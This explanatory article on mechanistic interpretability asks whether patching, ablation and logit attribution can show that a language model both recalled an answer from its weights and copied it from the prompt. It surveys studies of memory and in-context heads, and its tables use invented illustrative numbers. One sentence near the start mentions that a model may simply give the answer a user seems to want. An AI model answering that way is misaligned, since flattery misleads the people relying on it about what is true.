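# Can internal evidence show that a language model both recalled and copied the same answer?

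## What are the recall and copying routes, and what would it mean for both to contribute?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its answer to a factual question can come from two sources. One is parametric knowledge, the facts that training leaves in the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how the network computes. The other is the prompt, the text the user supplies, which may state the answer. Much of the research on these two sources is about cases where they disagree. When they agree, it is hard to tell which one the model used, or whether it used both.

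Given the prompt "The capital of France is Paris. Q: What is the capital of France? A:", a language model will almost certainly output "Paris" next, but most models would output it even without the first sentence. The recall route is the computation that produces the answer from facts in the weights. The copying route is the computation that moves the answer stated in the prompt to the position where the model predicts the next word. Either route could produce this "Paris", or both could contribute to it.

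The difference can matter in practice because, as Variengien and Winsor (2023) note in *Look Before You Leap*, many internal processes can lead to the same output, only some of them trustworthy. A model may answer from the information it has, or it may just give the answer the user seems to want.

### Inside the model

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token gets a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers adds to it one after another. The vector at a token position, as the layers update it, is called the residual stream, a term Variengien and Winsor take from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

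Two kinds of component add information to the stream: attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head gives a weight to each position up to its own, gathers information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. An MLP layer processes each position separately, so the "Paris" in the first sentence can affect the answer only if attention heads carry information from it to the position where the model predicts the answer.

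At the last position, here the colon after "A", the model turns the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, the score is a sum as well, if one leaves aside a normalisation step:

logit(Paris) = u · x₀ + u · a₁ + u · m₁ + … + u · a_L + u · m_L

Here u is the model's output vector for "Paris", x₀ is the starting vector at the last position, and a and m are what the attention heads and the MLP layer add there in each of the L layers. Measuring each term separately is called direct logit attribution. It counts only what a component itself writes to the last position, not its effect on the answer through other components. Researchers often apply it to a logit difference, the score of the answer minus the score of a chosen alternative such as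 "London".

### The recall route

The usual account of recall goes back to two studies of older models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes sentences like "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They ran each sentence three times, starting with an ordinary "clean" run. In the "corrupted" run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which tends to lower the probability of the correct answer. In the third run, they kept the noise but set one internal state back to its clean value, and measured how much of the lost probability this restored.

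Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the MLP contribution peaked at 6.6 points, while attention contributed only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the last token of the prompt.

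Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out the steps in more detail in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. If the prompt were just "The capital of France is", their account would be as follows.

First, the early MLP layers enrich the vector at "France" with many things related to France, not only its capital. To test this, Geva and colleagues measured what share of the 50 top-scoring tokens for the subject's vector were words associated with the subject on Wikipedia. The share approached 50% in the later layers. Cancelling the early MLP layers at the subject's position reduced it by about 88%, while cancelling attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

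Second, information about the relation, here "capital of", moves to the last position. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the words outside the subject, the probability of the answer fell by 35% to 45%.

Third, attention heads at the last position use the relation to pick the right attribute out of the enriched vector for "France". Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. In the subject's vector, the attribute ranked on average about 1,000th among all tokens before the heads promoted it to the top, so recall runs partly through attention heads, although people often associate it with MLP layers.

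Support for this account depends on the method and the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) repeated the MLP test on GPT-2 XL, using a different subject instead of random noise, and found a much weaker peak at the middle MLP layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the last subject token.

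*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes a different order of events for capitals. In GPT-2 small, attention heads carry the country's name to the last position, where a later MLP layer turns "France" into "Paris". One of those heads can also do part of this conversion. In all these accounts, the model starts from "France" and retrieves "Paris" from its weights. The accounts differ on where "Paris" first appears, which an experimenter needs to know to switch recall off.

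### The copying route

Copying instead uses the "Paris" already in the text. The best-known components that copy are induction heads, the subject of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises B's score as the next token. A prompt that repeats a sentence, such as "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of France is", fits this pattern.

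Induction heads fit the version with a question less well, since the words just before the gap do not appear earlier in the prompt. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) distinguishes induction heads from retrieval heads, which copy a needed piece of text from far back in the context to answer a query. To do this, a retrieval head has to attend to the token that holds the answer.

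A prompt may mention many cities, so something must direct the copying heads to the right token. Variengien and Winsor studied this in 18 models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters. They took the middle-layer residual stream at the last position of a prompt that asked for the city in a story, and inserted it into a run on a different story with a different question. The model answered with the city of the second story. So the middle layers at the last position represented the request, and later layers retrieved the matching answer from the text. When the researchers forced this division on the models, the correct token kept more than 70% of its original probability in 98 of 106 model-task pairs.

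In the copying route for the Paris prompt, the middle layers at the colon would build up a request for the capital of France. Heads in later layers would then attend to "Paris" in the first sentence and write it to the last position, raising the logit of "Paris".

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, observed both routes on the same prompts. They gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In the early layers, the true answer, "Apple", showed up most strongly at the subject's position, while the stated answer, "Google", showed up at its own position. Later, attention layers wrote most of the information about both answers to the last position.

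A route is a computation, so the same head may serve in both. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The routes can also mix earlier in the network. In the Paris prompt, the second "France" comes after the stated answer, so a head could carry "Paris" from the first sentence into the vector at "France", where the MLP layers are also building up a representation of the same fact.

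### Conflict prompts and agreement prompts

A conflict prompt states a different answer from the one the model gives without any context. If the prompt begins "The capital of France is London", "London" in the output points to copying and "Paris" points to recall. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) built 62,992 prompts like this by pairing each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others. The models they tested gave one of the two expected cities at least 80% of the time, and the larger ones, up to 2.8 billion parameters, favoured the memorised city more. On the "Redefine" prompts, however, GPT-2 small favoured the stated city in 96% of cases.

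An agreement prompt, such as the Paris prompt, states the same answer that the model gives without context. Its output can't show how much each route contributed, because recall and copying both add to the score for "Paris". A total of 10 could be 10 from recall and 0 from copying, 0 from recall and 10 from copying, or 5 from each, and the model would print "Paris" in every case. In the conflict prompt, recall adds to the score for "Paris" and copying adds to the score for "London", so the output depends on which adds more.

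Measuring r and c on a conflict prompt doesn't reliably give their values for a prompt where the stated answer matches what the model knows. The output of a conflict prompt shows only which answer won, even if the other also had strong support. Ortu and colleagues found that the scores of the true and the stated answer both rose through the layers, to around 15 at the end. Swapping "Paris" for "London" also changes the run. A model may treat a sentence that contradicts its parametric knowledge differently from one that matches it, so r and c may differ between the two prompts.

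### Patching and ablation

Because the output reveals so little, researchers change something inside the model and observe the effect. In activation patching, they save an internal activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, from a run on one prompt and use it to replace the same activation in a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers can insert an MLP output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and check whether the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer shows where the model handles the difference between the two landmarks.

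Patching can be done in two directions. Both need a clean prompt, for which the model produces the answer under study, and a corrupted prompt, for which it does not. For example, the clean prompt could be "The capital of France is" and the corrupted prompt "The capital of Poland is".

Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. For example, we run the France prompt but replace the MLP output at "France" with the MLP output at "Poland" from the corrupted run. If the score for "Paris" drops, the clean run depended on the original activation.

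Denoising reverses this by running the Poland prompt and inserting the MLP output from "France". If the model then outputs "Paris", that activation was enough to restore the answer. Meng and colleagues' third run was also denoising, but it used noise instead of a second country. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric, because a component can be enough to restore an answer without being needed for it, or needed without being enough.

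Ablation can be done without a second prompt. It removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts, though an experimenter can also use its value on another input. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences, which they had to learn from the context. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little or no harm. In the Paris prompt, however, recall could also supply the answer, so the model might still say "Paris" with every copying head set to zero. The experimenter could then miss that the copying route had contributed.

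Patching picks up only what differs between the two runs, so the result also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. If we change only the stated "Paris" to "London", patching will mostly trace the copying route. Changing "France" to "Poland" in the question disturbs both routes, because recall starts from the country's name and the request that steers the copying heads also contains it.

### Five meanings of "both routes contribute"

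Someone who says that both routes contributed to "Paris" may mean any of these:

1. Each route can produce "Paris" alone.
2. Each route is active in the intact run, that is, the run with nothing patched or ablated.
3. Each route adds to the score of "Paris" in that run.
4. Removing either route lowers the score.
5. The model stops saying "Paris" only when both routes are gone.

The easiest claim to support is that each route can produce an answer alone. If the model answers "Paris" when given only the question, recall is enough. If it answers "London" after being told "London", copying can produce an answer without help from memory. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) could push models from either behaviour to the other by adding vectors to their internal states, though copying was easier to induce than recall. But showing that a route can produce an answer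 does not show that it did so in a given case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who both aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire. This is preemption, where one cause produces the effect while a second that would have been enough is blocked or stays idle. If both had fired and both shots had been fatal, it would be overdetermination, where two causes are active and each would have been enough. On the Paris prompt, preemption would mean, for example, that copying produces "Paris" and the recall route never starts, while overdetermination would mean that both routes produce it.

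The two routes can also contribute additively, with each raising the answer's score by some amount and the amounts adding up. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, expects this to be common in neural networks when several causes contribute to one effect. The answer can still be overdetermined, because both routes may add to the score of "Paris" while each is strong enough to make it the top token by itself.

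The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the differences. Each entry is the logit of "Paris" minus that of the highest-scoring alternative, and the model outputs "Paris" whenever this is positive.

| Case | Intact run | Copying removed | Recall removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, each route strong | 8 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Additive, each route weak | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Both active, with a ceiling | 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
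| Preemption, with recall idle | 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 |

With two strong additive routes, all five claims are true, but an experimenter who looked only at probabilities would see little change after removing the copying route. Removing it lowers the logit difference between "Paris" and a single rival from 8 to 4, but lowers the probability of "Paris" only from 99.97% to 98.2%.

If the recall and copying routes are both weak, neither can produce the answer alone, and removing either one is enough to lose it. Both clearly contribute in this case, which is more likely for an obscure capital than for Paris.

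The ceiling case follows an example of Mueller's, in which two components feed a third whose response levels off. Once one of the two has pushed that response near its limit, the other makes almost no difference. Both routes are active here, but removing one changes nothing. In the preemption case, the recall route is idle until the copying route is removed, and then it takes over in full. Its row is identical to the one above it. Measuring the score under every combination of removals therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, even though both routes were at work in the first and only copying was at work in the second. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to find out what the recall route was doing while the copying route was still in place.

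## Does attention mean copying, and do MLP layers mean recall?

To find out what the recall route was doing while copying was in place, an experimenter can leave the run intact and measure how much each component adds to the score of "Paris". But comparing the total for attention heads with the total for MLP layers would not separate copying from recall. Copying does depend on attention, and much of the early work on recall pointed to MLP layers, but attention heads also do a large part of recall, and in at least one model an MLP layer matters a great deal for copying.

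### Direct logit attribution

Just before a model computes its logits, it normalises the final vector at the last position, which mostly means dividing it by a number s that reflects the vector's size. Every component affects s, so the logit is not strictly a sum of separate contributions. Researchers get around this by holding s at the value it had in the run they are studying. The sum given earlier for the logit of "Paris" then becomes:

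logit(Paris) = (u · x₀ + Σ u · a + Σ u · m) / s + b

The first sum now runs over every attention head, the second runs over every MLP layer, and b is a constant. As before, u is the model's output vector for "Paris". A term is large when the component's output points in the direction of u, and researchers then say the component "writes" the answer.

Adding the same amount to every token's logit does not change the probabilities, so a logit is meaningful only relative to other logits. Some researchers use the difference between two tokens' logits, while others subtract the average logit of the whole vocabulary.

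In an invented model whose vectors have two entries, the output vector for "Paris" minus the one for "London" is (2, −1), and s is 2.

| Component | What it adds at the last position | Contribution to "Paris" over "London" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | (4, 2) | (8 − 2) / 2 = 3 |
| Head B | (1, −1) | (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 |
| MLP layer | (3, 1) | (6 − 1) / 2 = 2.5 |
| Everything else | (2, 2) | (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 |
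| Total | (10, 4) | 8 |

Both heads and the MLP layer write "Paris", but the table doesn't show where that answer came from. Suppose head A copies "Paris" from the first sentence of the prompt, and the MLP layer responds to head A's output by strengthening it. Suppose also that head B reads from "France", where earlier MLP layers have looked up the capital. Then 5.5 of the 8 points depend on copying.

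Now suppose head A reads from "France" and head B copies, while the MLP layer turns "France" into "Paris" using its own weights, as Lv and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Then only 1.5 points depend on copying, but every number in the table stays the same.

A head's output is a weighted sum of information from the positions it attends to, so we can also split its contribution by position. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) did this for Pythia-2.8b in *Summing Up The Facts*. On the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", one head added 1.26 to the logit of "Italy", with 0.96 coming from "The Colosseum" and 0.30 from "is in the country of". On the Paris prompt, the same calculation would show how much of head A's 3 points came from the stated "Paris".

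This identifies the position a head reads from, which may not be where the information started. Chughtai and colleagues warn that a model may store information on intermediate tokens in longer prompts, and they found an example even in a short prompt. A head in the larger Pythia-6.9b attended only to words like "plays the sport of", yet it favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped those words from attending to the athlete's name, the head favoured the same set of sports for every athlete, so information about the athlete had already moved to the words the head was reading. Similarly, a head that reads "Paris" from the vector at the second "France" may be passing on information from the first sentence.

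### Attention heads in recall

The main experiments of Chughtai and colleagues were about recall alone. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as a country's capital or an athlete's sport. They avoided most facts whose answer the model could copy, such as the city of the Sydney Opera House. In Pythia-2.8b, they found four mechanisms that raise the score of the right answer:

- Subject heads take information mainly from the subject, whatever the question. One of them raises "basketball" even on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
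- Relation heads take information mainly from the words that state the relation. For a question about a country, they raise many countries and do not favour the right one.
- Mixed heads take information from both places.
- MLP layers at the last position also raise many answers of the right type, again without favouring the right one.

Most of these mechanisms cannot do the task alone, but their contributions to the right answer add up. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One process adds a point if the number is divisible by 2, another adds a point if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5, so only multiples of 6 score above zero. The partial answers are still visible in the model's output. On the Colosseum prompt, the second-ranked token was "Albania", which fits the relation but not the subject, and the third was "Rome", which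 fits the subject but not the relation.

Across all the prompts, subject heads contributed 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These figures exclude several components that lower the logit. Attention heads contributed 69% in total, even though most of the prompts gave them nothing to copy. If we equated attention with copying, we would conclude that copying produced most of these answers.

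The MLP layers' 30% doesn't measure recall either. At the last position, these layers mostly raise the logits of all sports or all countries. According to Meng and Geva and their colleagues, MLP layers look up information earlier, at the subject's position. Direct logit attribution counts that contribution as part of the output of the heads that later carry the result to the last position.

To check that each mechanism mattered, Chughtai and colleagues removed only its direct contribution to the logits, because later components can compensate for an ordinary ablation (self-repair). They measured the loss, which rises as the probability of the right answer falls. On questions about capitals, the loss rose by 67% without the subject heads, 91% without the mixed heads, 206% without the relation heads and 223% without the MLP layers. The effects varied a lot between relations. Removing the relation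 heads raised the loss by 710% on questions about the country of a landmark, but by only 11% on questions about the main nutrient in a food.

Recall alone involves several components that write the same answer, and some of them would write it for any question about a city. So if five components write "Paris" on an agreement prompt, that alone doesn't show that the model both recalled and copied the answer.

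*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) showed that three more recent models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it, also have heads that carry facts from the weights. The paper used AttnLRP, which works backwards through the network from the answer's logit and divides that score among the components that led to it. Unlike direct logit attribution, AttnLRP also counts a head's effects through later components.

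The researchers applied it in two conditions. In the open-book condition, a passage stated a false answer, and they traced that answer's score. In the closed-book condition, there was no passage, and they traced the score of the right answer on questions the model got right. They subtracted each head's average closed-book score from its average open-book score. They called the 100 heads with the highest results in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest results parametric heads.

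To test the labels, Kahardipraja and colleagues set heads to zero and measured how much of the reference answer the model's output still contained. In Llama 3.1, they removed in-context heads from open-book runs and parametric heads from closed-book runs. Removing 20 heads lowered performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and condition, and removing 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%. Removing randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. The effects carried over to a set of questions that the researchers had not used to select the heads.

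They also showed that parametric heads can supply a fact that appears nowhere in the prompt. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about one person, saved the outputs of 50 parametric heads, and inserted them, usually after amplifying them, into a question about another person. Outputs saved while Mistral processed "John Steinbeck worked as" made it answer "Salinas, California" when asked where Paul McCartney was born. Salinas is Steinbeck's birthplace, and neither prompt mentioned it.

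On this test, Llama scored 39 out of 100 with the selected heads, Mistral 44 and Gemma 35, compared with 7, 13 and 7 with random heads. The selected heads were carrying knowledge about Steinbeck from the weights. Under the shortcut, this would count as copying.

### MLP layers in copying

An MLP layer can't copy on its own, but it can process what attention heads have copied. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuits behind copied and recalled answers in Vicuna-7B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B. A circuit is the set of connected components that produces a behaviour, and extractive question answering means taking the answer from a text in the prompt.

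They started with 1,000 factual questions, each with a passage written by another model. To get the model to copy, they replaced the answer in the passage with a similar but wrong one. For example, one passage placed Vinson Massif in Africa instead of Antarctica. To get the model to answer from memory, they replaced the answer in the passage with a dash.

They then took one component's output from a run with an unrelated passage and question and patched it into the original run. They held all later components at their original values, so the patch could affect the logits only directly. A component's score was 1 minus the probability that the patched model gave to its original answer. A score of 1 meant that the patch had reduced this probability to 0.

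For copying, patching about ten attention heads was enough for a score above 0.95 in all three models. For memory, Basu and colleagues needed to patch more than 30 heads to get a fairly high score, and MLP layers mattered more than they did for copying. So far, the results fit the idea that heads copy and MLP layers recall.

Llama-3-8B was the exception. Its last MLP layer alone scored 0.9 on the copying questions, almost as much as the best group of heads. The layer was probably strengthening an answer that the heads had already moved to the last position. If so, counting MLP layers as recall would show a large contribution from memory on questions where the model's answer contradicted its memory.

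Basu and colleagues describe the overlap between the two circuits as low, but their published lists show a fair number of shared heads. In Llama-3-8B, 6 of the 14 heads in the copying circuit are also among the 83 in the memory circuit. The model has 1,024 heads, so we would expect about one shared head by chance. The top head on the memory list is third on the copying list. The memory circuit also includes 3 of the 14 copying heads in Vicuna and 4 of the 14 in Phi-3.

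They could also push the model from one kind of answer to the other. On the memory questions, when they increased attention to the spot in the passage where the answer should have been, the model answered from the passage 92% of the time. When they instead removed the main MLP layers of the memory circuit, it answered from the passage 68% of the time. This is good evidence that the circuits have different effects, even though they share parts.

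In each model, they also found a head that attends sharply to the answer in the passage, and they used it to identify the source of copied answers. But the head attended strongly to that spot even when the model answered from memory. So on the Paris prompt, a head's attention to the stated "Paris" doesn't prove that copying produced the output. The experimenter also has to check what the head writes.

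### Do labels from conflict prompts carry over?

A component's type is a poor guide to whether it recalls or copies an answer, so researchers have tried to label individual attention heads. Yu and colleagues introduced the terms "memory head" and "in-context head" in their study of false capitals. On 200 of their conflict prompts, they measured how much each head in Pythia-1.4b added to the logit of the memorised city compared with that of the city stated in the prompt.

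The labels worked well for capitals. Yu and colleagues multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7, which reversed its effect and slightly weakened it. The share of answers giving the stated city rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share giving the memorised city fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening memory was harder, and adjusting a single head raised memorised answers to about 50% at most.

The same change failed on other kinds of facts, where it reduced both memorised and stated answers. The head's weights mainly promote geographical words, so it was a memory head for questions about capitals but not for facts in general.

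Jin and colleagues took the idea further in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024). According to *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025), they assume that some heads promote only remembered answers and others only answers from the context. If so, removing heads of one kind should strengthen the influence of the other source.

None of this applies directly to an agreement prompt, because the score that Yu and colleagues used is the memorised answer's logit minus the stated answer's logit. On the Paris prompt, both answers are "Paris", so the score is zero for every head. An experimenter therefore has to label the heads using other prompts and assume that they keep the same roles on this one.

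Some results from Kahardipraja and colleagues make that assumption doubtful. Removing in-context heads also lowered performance in the closed-book condition, where there was no passage to copy from. They attribute this to many in-context heads also reading the question. If we removed all these heads when running the Paris prompt, we might damage recall as well as copying, and then wrongly attribute the whole drop to the loss of copying.

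The effects also depended on the number of heads removed. With a false passage, removing 60 in-context heads raised Llama's score for the true answer from 9.5 to 35.1, but removing 100 raised it only to 16.9. If these heads only copied, removing more of them should not have lowered the remembered answer's score.

Kahardipraja and colleagues also tested the effect of removing heads on prompts whose passage stated the true answer, and performance fell there too. But not all of these were agreement prompts. Llama scored 88 with such passages and only 52 with no passage, so it could not produce many of the answers from memory. Removing the heads that draw on the passage should lower performance on those questions.

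Li and colleagues tested directly whether heads keep their roles. They asked Gemma-2b for capitals on three kinds of prompt: one with no false statement, one with a single false sentence, and one with a longer passage that argued for the false answer. They found the heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false city after a single false sentence. By the usual definition, these are the strongest memory heads. They then removed the same heads from the model and ran it on the prompts with the longer passage.

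| Head removed | Change in probability of the stated city, single sentence | Change in probability of the stated city, longer passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads had the opposite effect on the longer passages, where removing them made the model less likely to repeat the false city and more likely to give the remembered one. The effects of removing larger components were also inconsistent. Removing all the attention heads in a layer raised the probability of the remembered answer on all three kinds of prompt for only 6 of the 26 layers, and removing the MLP layer did so for only one.

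The effects of removing several heads were not additive either. On the longer passages, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03 before any heads were removed. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. But removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14, although removing any one of the ten alone had raised the probability.

Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads write information from memory and context at the same time, and that what a head does depends on its input from earlier layers. They call this superposition. The ablations are stronger evidence that a head's role depends on the prompt than that one head writes both kinds of information. Removing a head changes everything downstream, so the measured effect can change sign even if the head's own output stays much the same.

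Either way, we can't assume the labels apply to the Paris prompt. If a head can switch roles between two prompts that both contradict the model's memory, it may also behave differently when the prompt agrees with that memory.

The routes may not be fully separate. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh and colleagues trained small transformers to label images after seeing labelled examples. The models could take the label from the examples or learn over time which label goes with which image. After long training, they settled on a mixture of the two, in which they used their weights to match the image to its label but succeeded only if the right label appeared somewhere in the context. This mixed strategy competed with ordinary learning from the examples but shared parts of its circuit.

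With the Paris prompt, a language model might similarly use what its weights store about France to choose which word in the text to copy. The output would then depend on both the weights and the first sentence, but there would be no separate recall and copying contributions to measure. Results from small models trained on images show that a transformer can learn to do this, but not that large language models do.

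### A case of parallel writing

Attribution works better when the possible sources are easier to tell apart. In *How to Think Step-by-Step* (2024), Dutta and colleagues studied Llama-2 7B as it reasoned in steps about invented categories. They found that several attention heads in the later half of the network wrote the same answer token in parallel. Some took it from the question, and others from the reasoning steps the model had already produced.

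Dutta and colleagues looked inside the model and found several simultaneous contributions to one answer. But all of the sources were in the prompt, and the model could not have known the answer beforehand because the categories were invented. They therefore had to distinguish between copying from one place in the prompt and copying from another, whereas an experimenter using the Paris prompt has to distinguish copying from recall.

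Suppose we find a head that attends to the stated "Paris" and adds 3 points to the logit difference between "Paris" and "London", and another that attends to the second "France" and adds 1.5. We measured these contributions in the unmodified run, so we know that both heads wrote "Paris" in that run. To count the 1.5 points as recall, we would also have to show that the information about "Paris" in the vector at "France" didn't come from the first sentence. Even if the 3 points are pure copying, subtracting them from the total of 8 leaves "Paris" 5 points ahead, so the model might still have answered "Paris" without them.

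## Why can patching one route miss it when the other is enough?

When copying supplies 3 of the 8 points by which "Paris" leads "London", the model still says "Paris" after an experimenter removes copying, but anyone who measures the lead will see it shrink. If either route alone would produce the full lead, removing one changes neither the answer nor the lead, and the experimenter may conclude that the route did nothing.

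### Causes that a single ablation cannot find

Mueller traces the problem to a theory of causation that most patching studies assume. According to this counterfactual theory, which the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1973, an event E depends on a cause C if E happens when C happens and would not have happened without C. Researchers test the second condition by ablation, which means removing a component and checking whether the effect disappears.

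Mueller argues that the test fails when an effect has two causes, each enough to produce it alone. If both assassins had fired fatal shots, removing either shot alone would not have saved the dictator, so by this test neither shot caused his death.

Such coincidences are rare in ordinary life, but Mueller expects them to be common in neural networks. Some of the many neurons in a layer are likely to have similar effects, and engineers can often remove large parts of a network without much loss in performance. Studies that ablate one component at a time therefore probably miss some causes, but it is unclear how many or what kind.

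He thinks preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination. If one component produces the answer and keeps a backup inactive, an experimenter can ablate the first component and then test the others again to see which has taken over. This works only if the first ablation has a visible effect. If the backup makes up for the whole loss, the experimenter will miss the first component's role too.

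With overdetermination, the experimenter doesn't know where to start and may have to search through sets of components. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which make 523,776 pairs, before counting larger groups or MLP layers. By 2024, researchers had found preemption in language models, but Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large one.

If we measure only the final answer, we can also miss a cause whose effects are visible earlier in the network. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived without it. Similarly, the recall route may change the input to a later component that the answer depends on, even though the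 answer would be the same without recall.

Mueller shows this with Pythia-70M, a small model that continues numbered lists. Earlier work had found that it predicts "4" after items 1, 2 and 3 through two mechanisms, one that promotes the next number in a sequence and one that copies elements of earlier lists. But that analysis had kept only parts that affected the final output, so the sequence mechanism seemed to start in one of the later layers, with nothing earlier leading to it. When Mueller instead measured effects on that mechanism's activation, he found earlier parts that detect numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

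To find redundant causes, he recommends both ablating a component when it is active and activating it when it is not. Researchers would then count the component as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, worked out what each direction can find. They treat a circuit as a graph in which edges carry the output of one component to another, and they distinguish three ways in which several inputs can combine at a later component:

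- In an AND gate, the later component has its effect only if all the inputs are present.
- In an OR gate, any one input is enough, and further inputs change nothing.
- In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own amount.

They built a toy transformer with two attention heads to illustrate this. Each head outputs 1, except in the ADDER version, where the second outputs 1.5. The next component takes the sum of the heads' outputs, x, and computes max(0, x − 1) for AND, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) for OR, and max(0, x) for ADDER.

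| Gate | Both heads | First head only | Second head only | Neither head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Noising starts with both heads working and corrupts one. In the AND gate, the output drops from 1 to 0 whichever head we corrupt, so noising detects both heads. In the OR gate, the output stays at 1, so noising detects neither. Denoising starts with neither head working and restores one. This raises the OR gate's output from 0 to 1 but leaves the AND gate's output at 0. Both methods detect both heads of the ADDER gate.

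If either recall or copying is enough to produce the answer on the Paris prompt (an OR gate), noising one route will have no effect. If both are needed (an AND gate), denoising only one will have no effect. The mixed strategy that Singh and colleagues found in small transformers resembles the second case, because it needed both a stored association and a label in the context.

Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising, and many also remove edges as they search. ACDC, for example, replaces the value each edge carries, one edge at a time, with the value from a corrupted run. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, the edge stays corrupted while the search continues.

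Suppose ACDC first tests the recall edge into an OR gate. Copying still supplies the answer, so the output hardly changes and ACDC discards the recall edge. When it then tests the copying edge, the model loses the answer because recall is already gone. ACDC keeps the copying edge, so the finished circuit shows only copying. If ACDC had tested the copying edge first, the circuit would show only recall.

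Another family of methods learns which edges to keep by rewarding circuits that reproduce the model's output and penalising large ones. These methods also keep only one input of an OR gate, because adding the second makes the circuit larger without changing its output. Which input they keep depends on the initial values used in learning.

Chen and colleagues address this by running both noising and denoising. They classify an edge as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. They tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a year later than one in the prompt, and making a pronoun agree with its noun.

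To check the labels, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component, 30 times for each component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage. Removing two ADDER edges did clearly more damage than removing one.

The combined circuits were also more complete, meaning that removing them hurt the model's performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. They also varied less across random seeds. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different seeds and counted the edges by which pairs differed. For circuits of 5,000 edges on the name task, pairs found by noising alone differed by 127 more edges than pairs found by the combined method when the search used ACDC, and by about 510 more when it used learned masks.

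The combined circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as the circuits found by noising alone. An experimenter who checks only whether a circuit gives the right answers would therefore not notice that half of an OR gate is missing.

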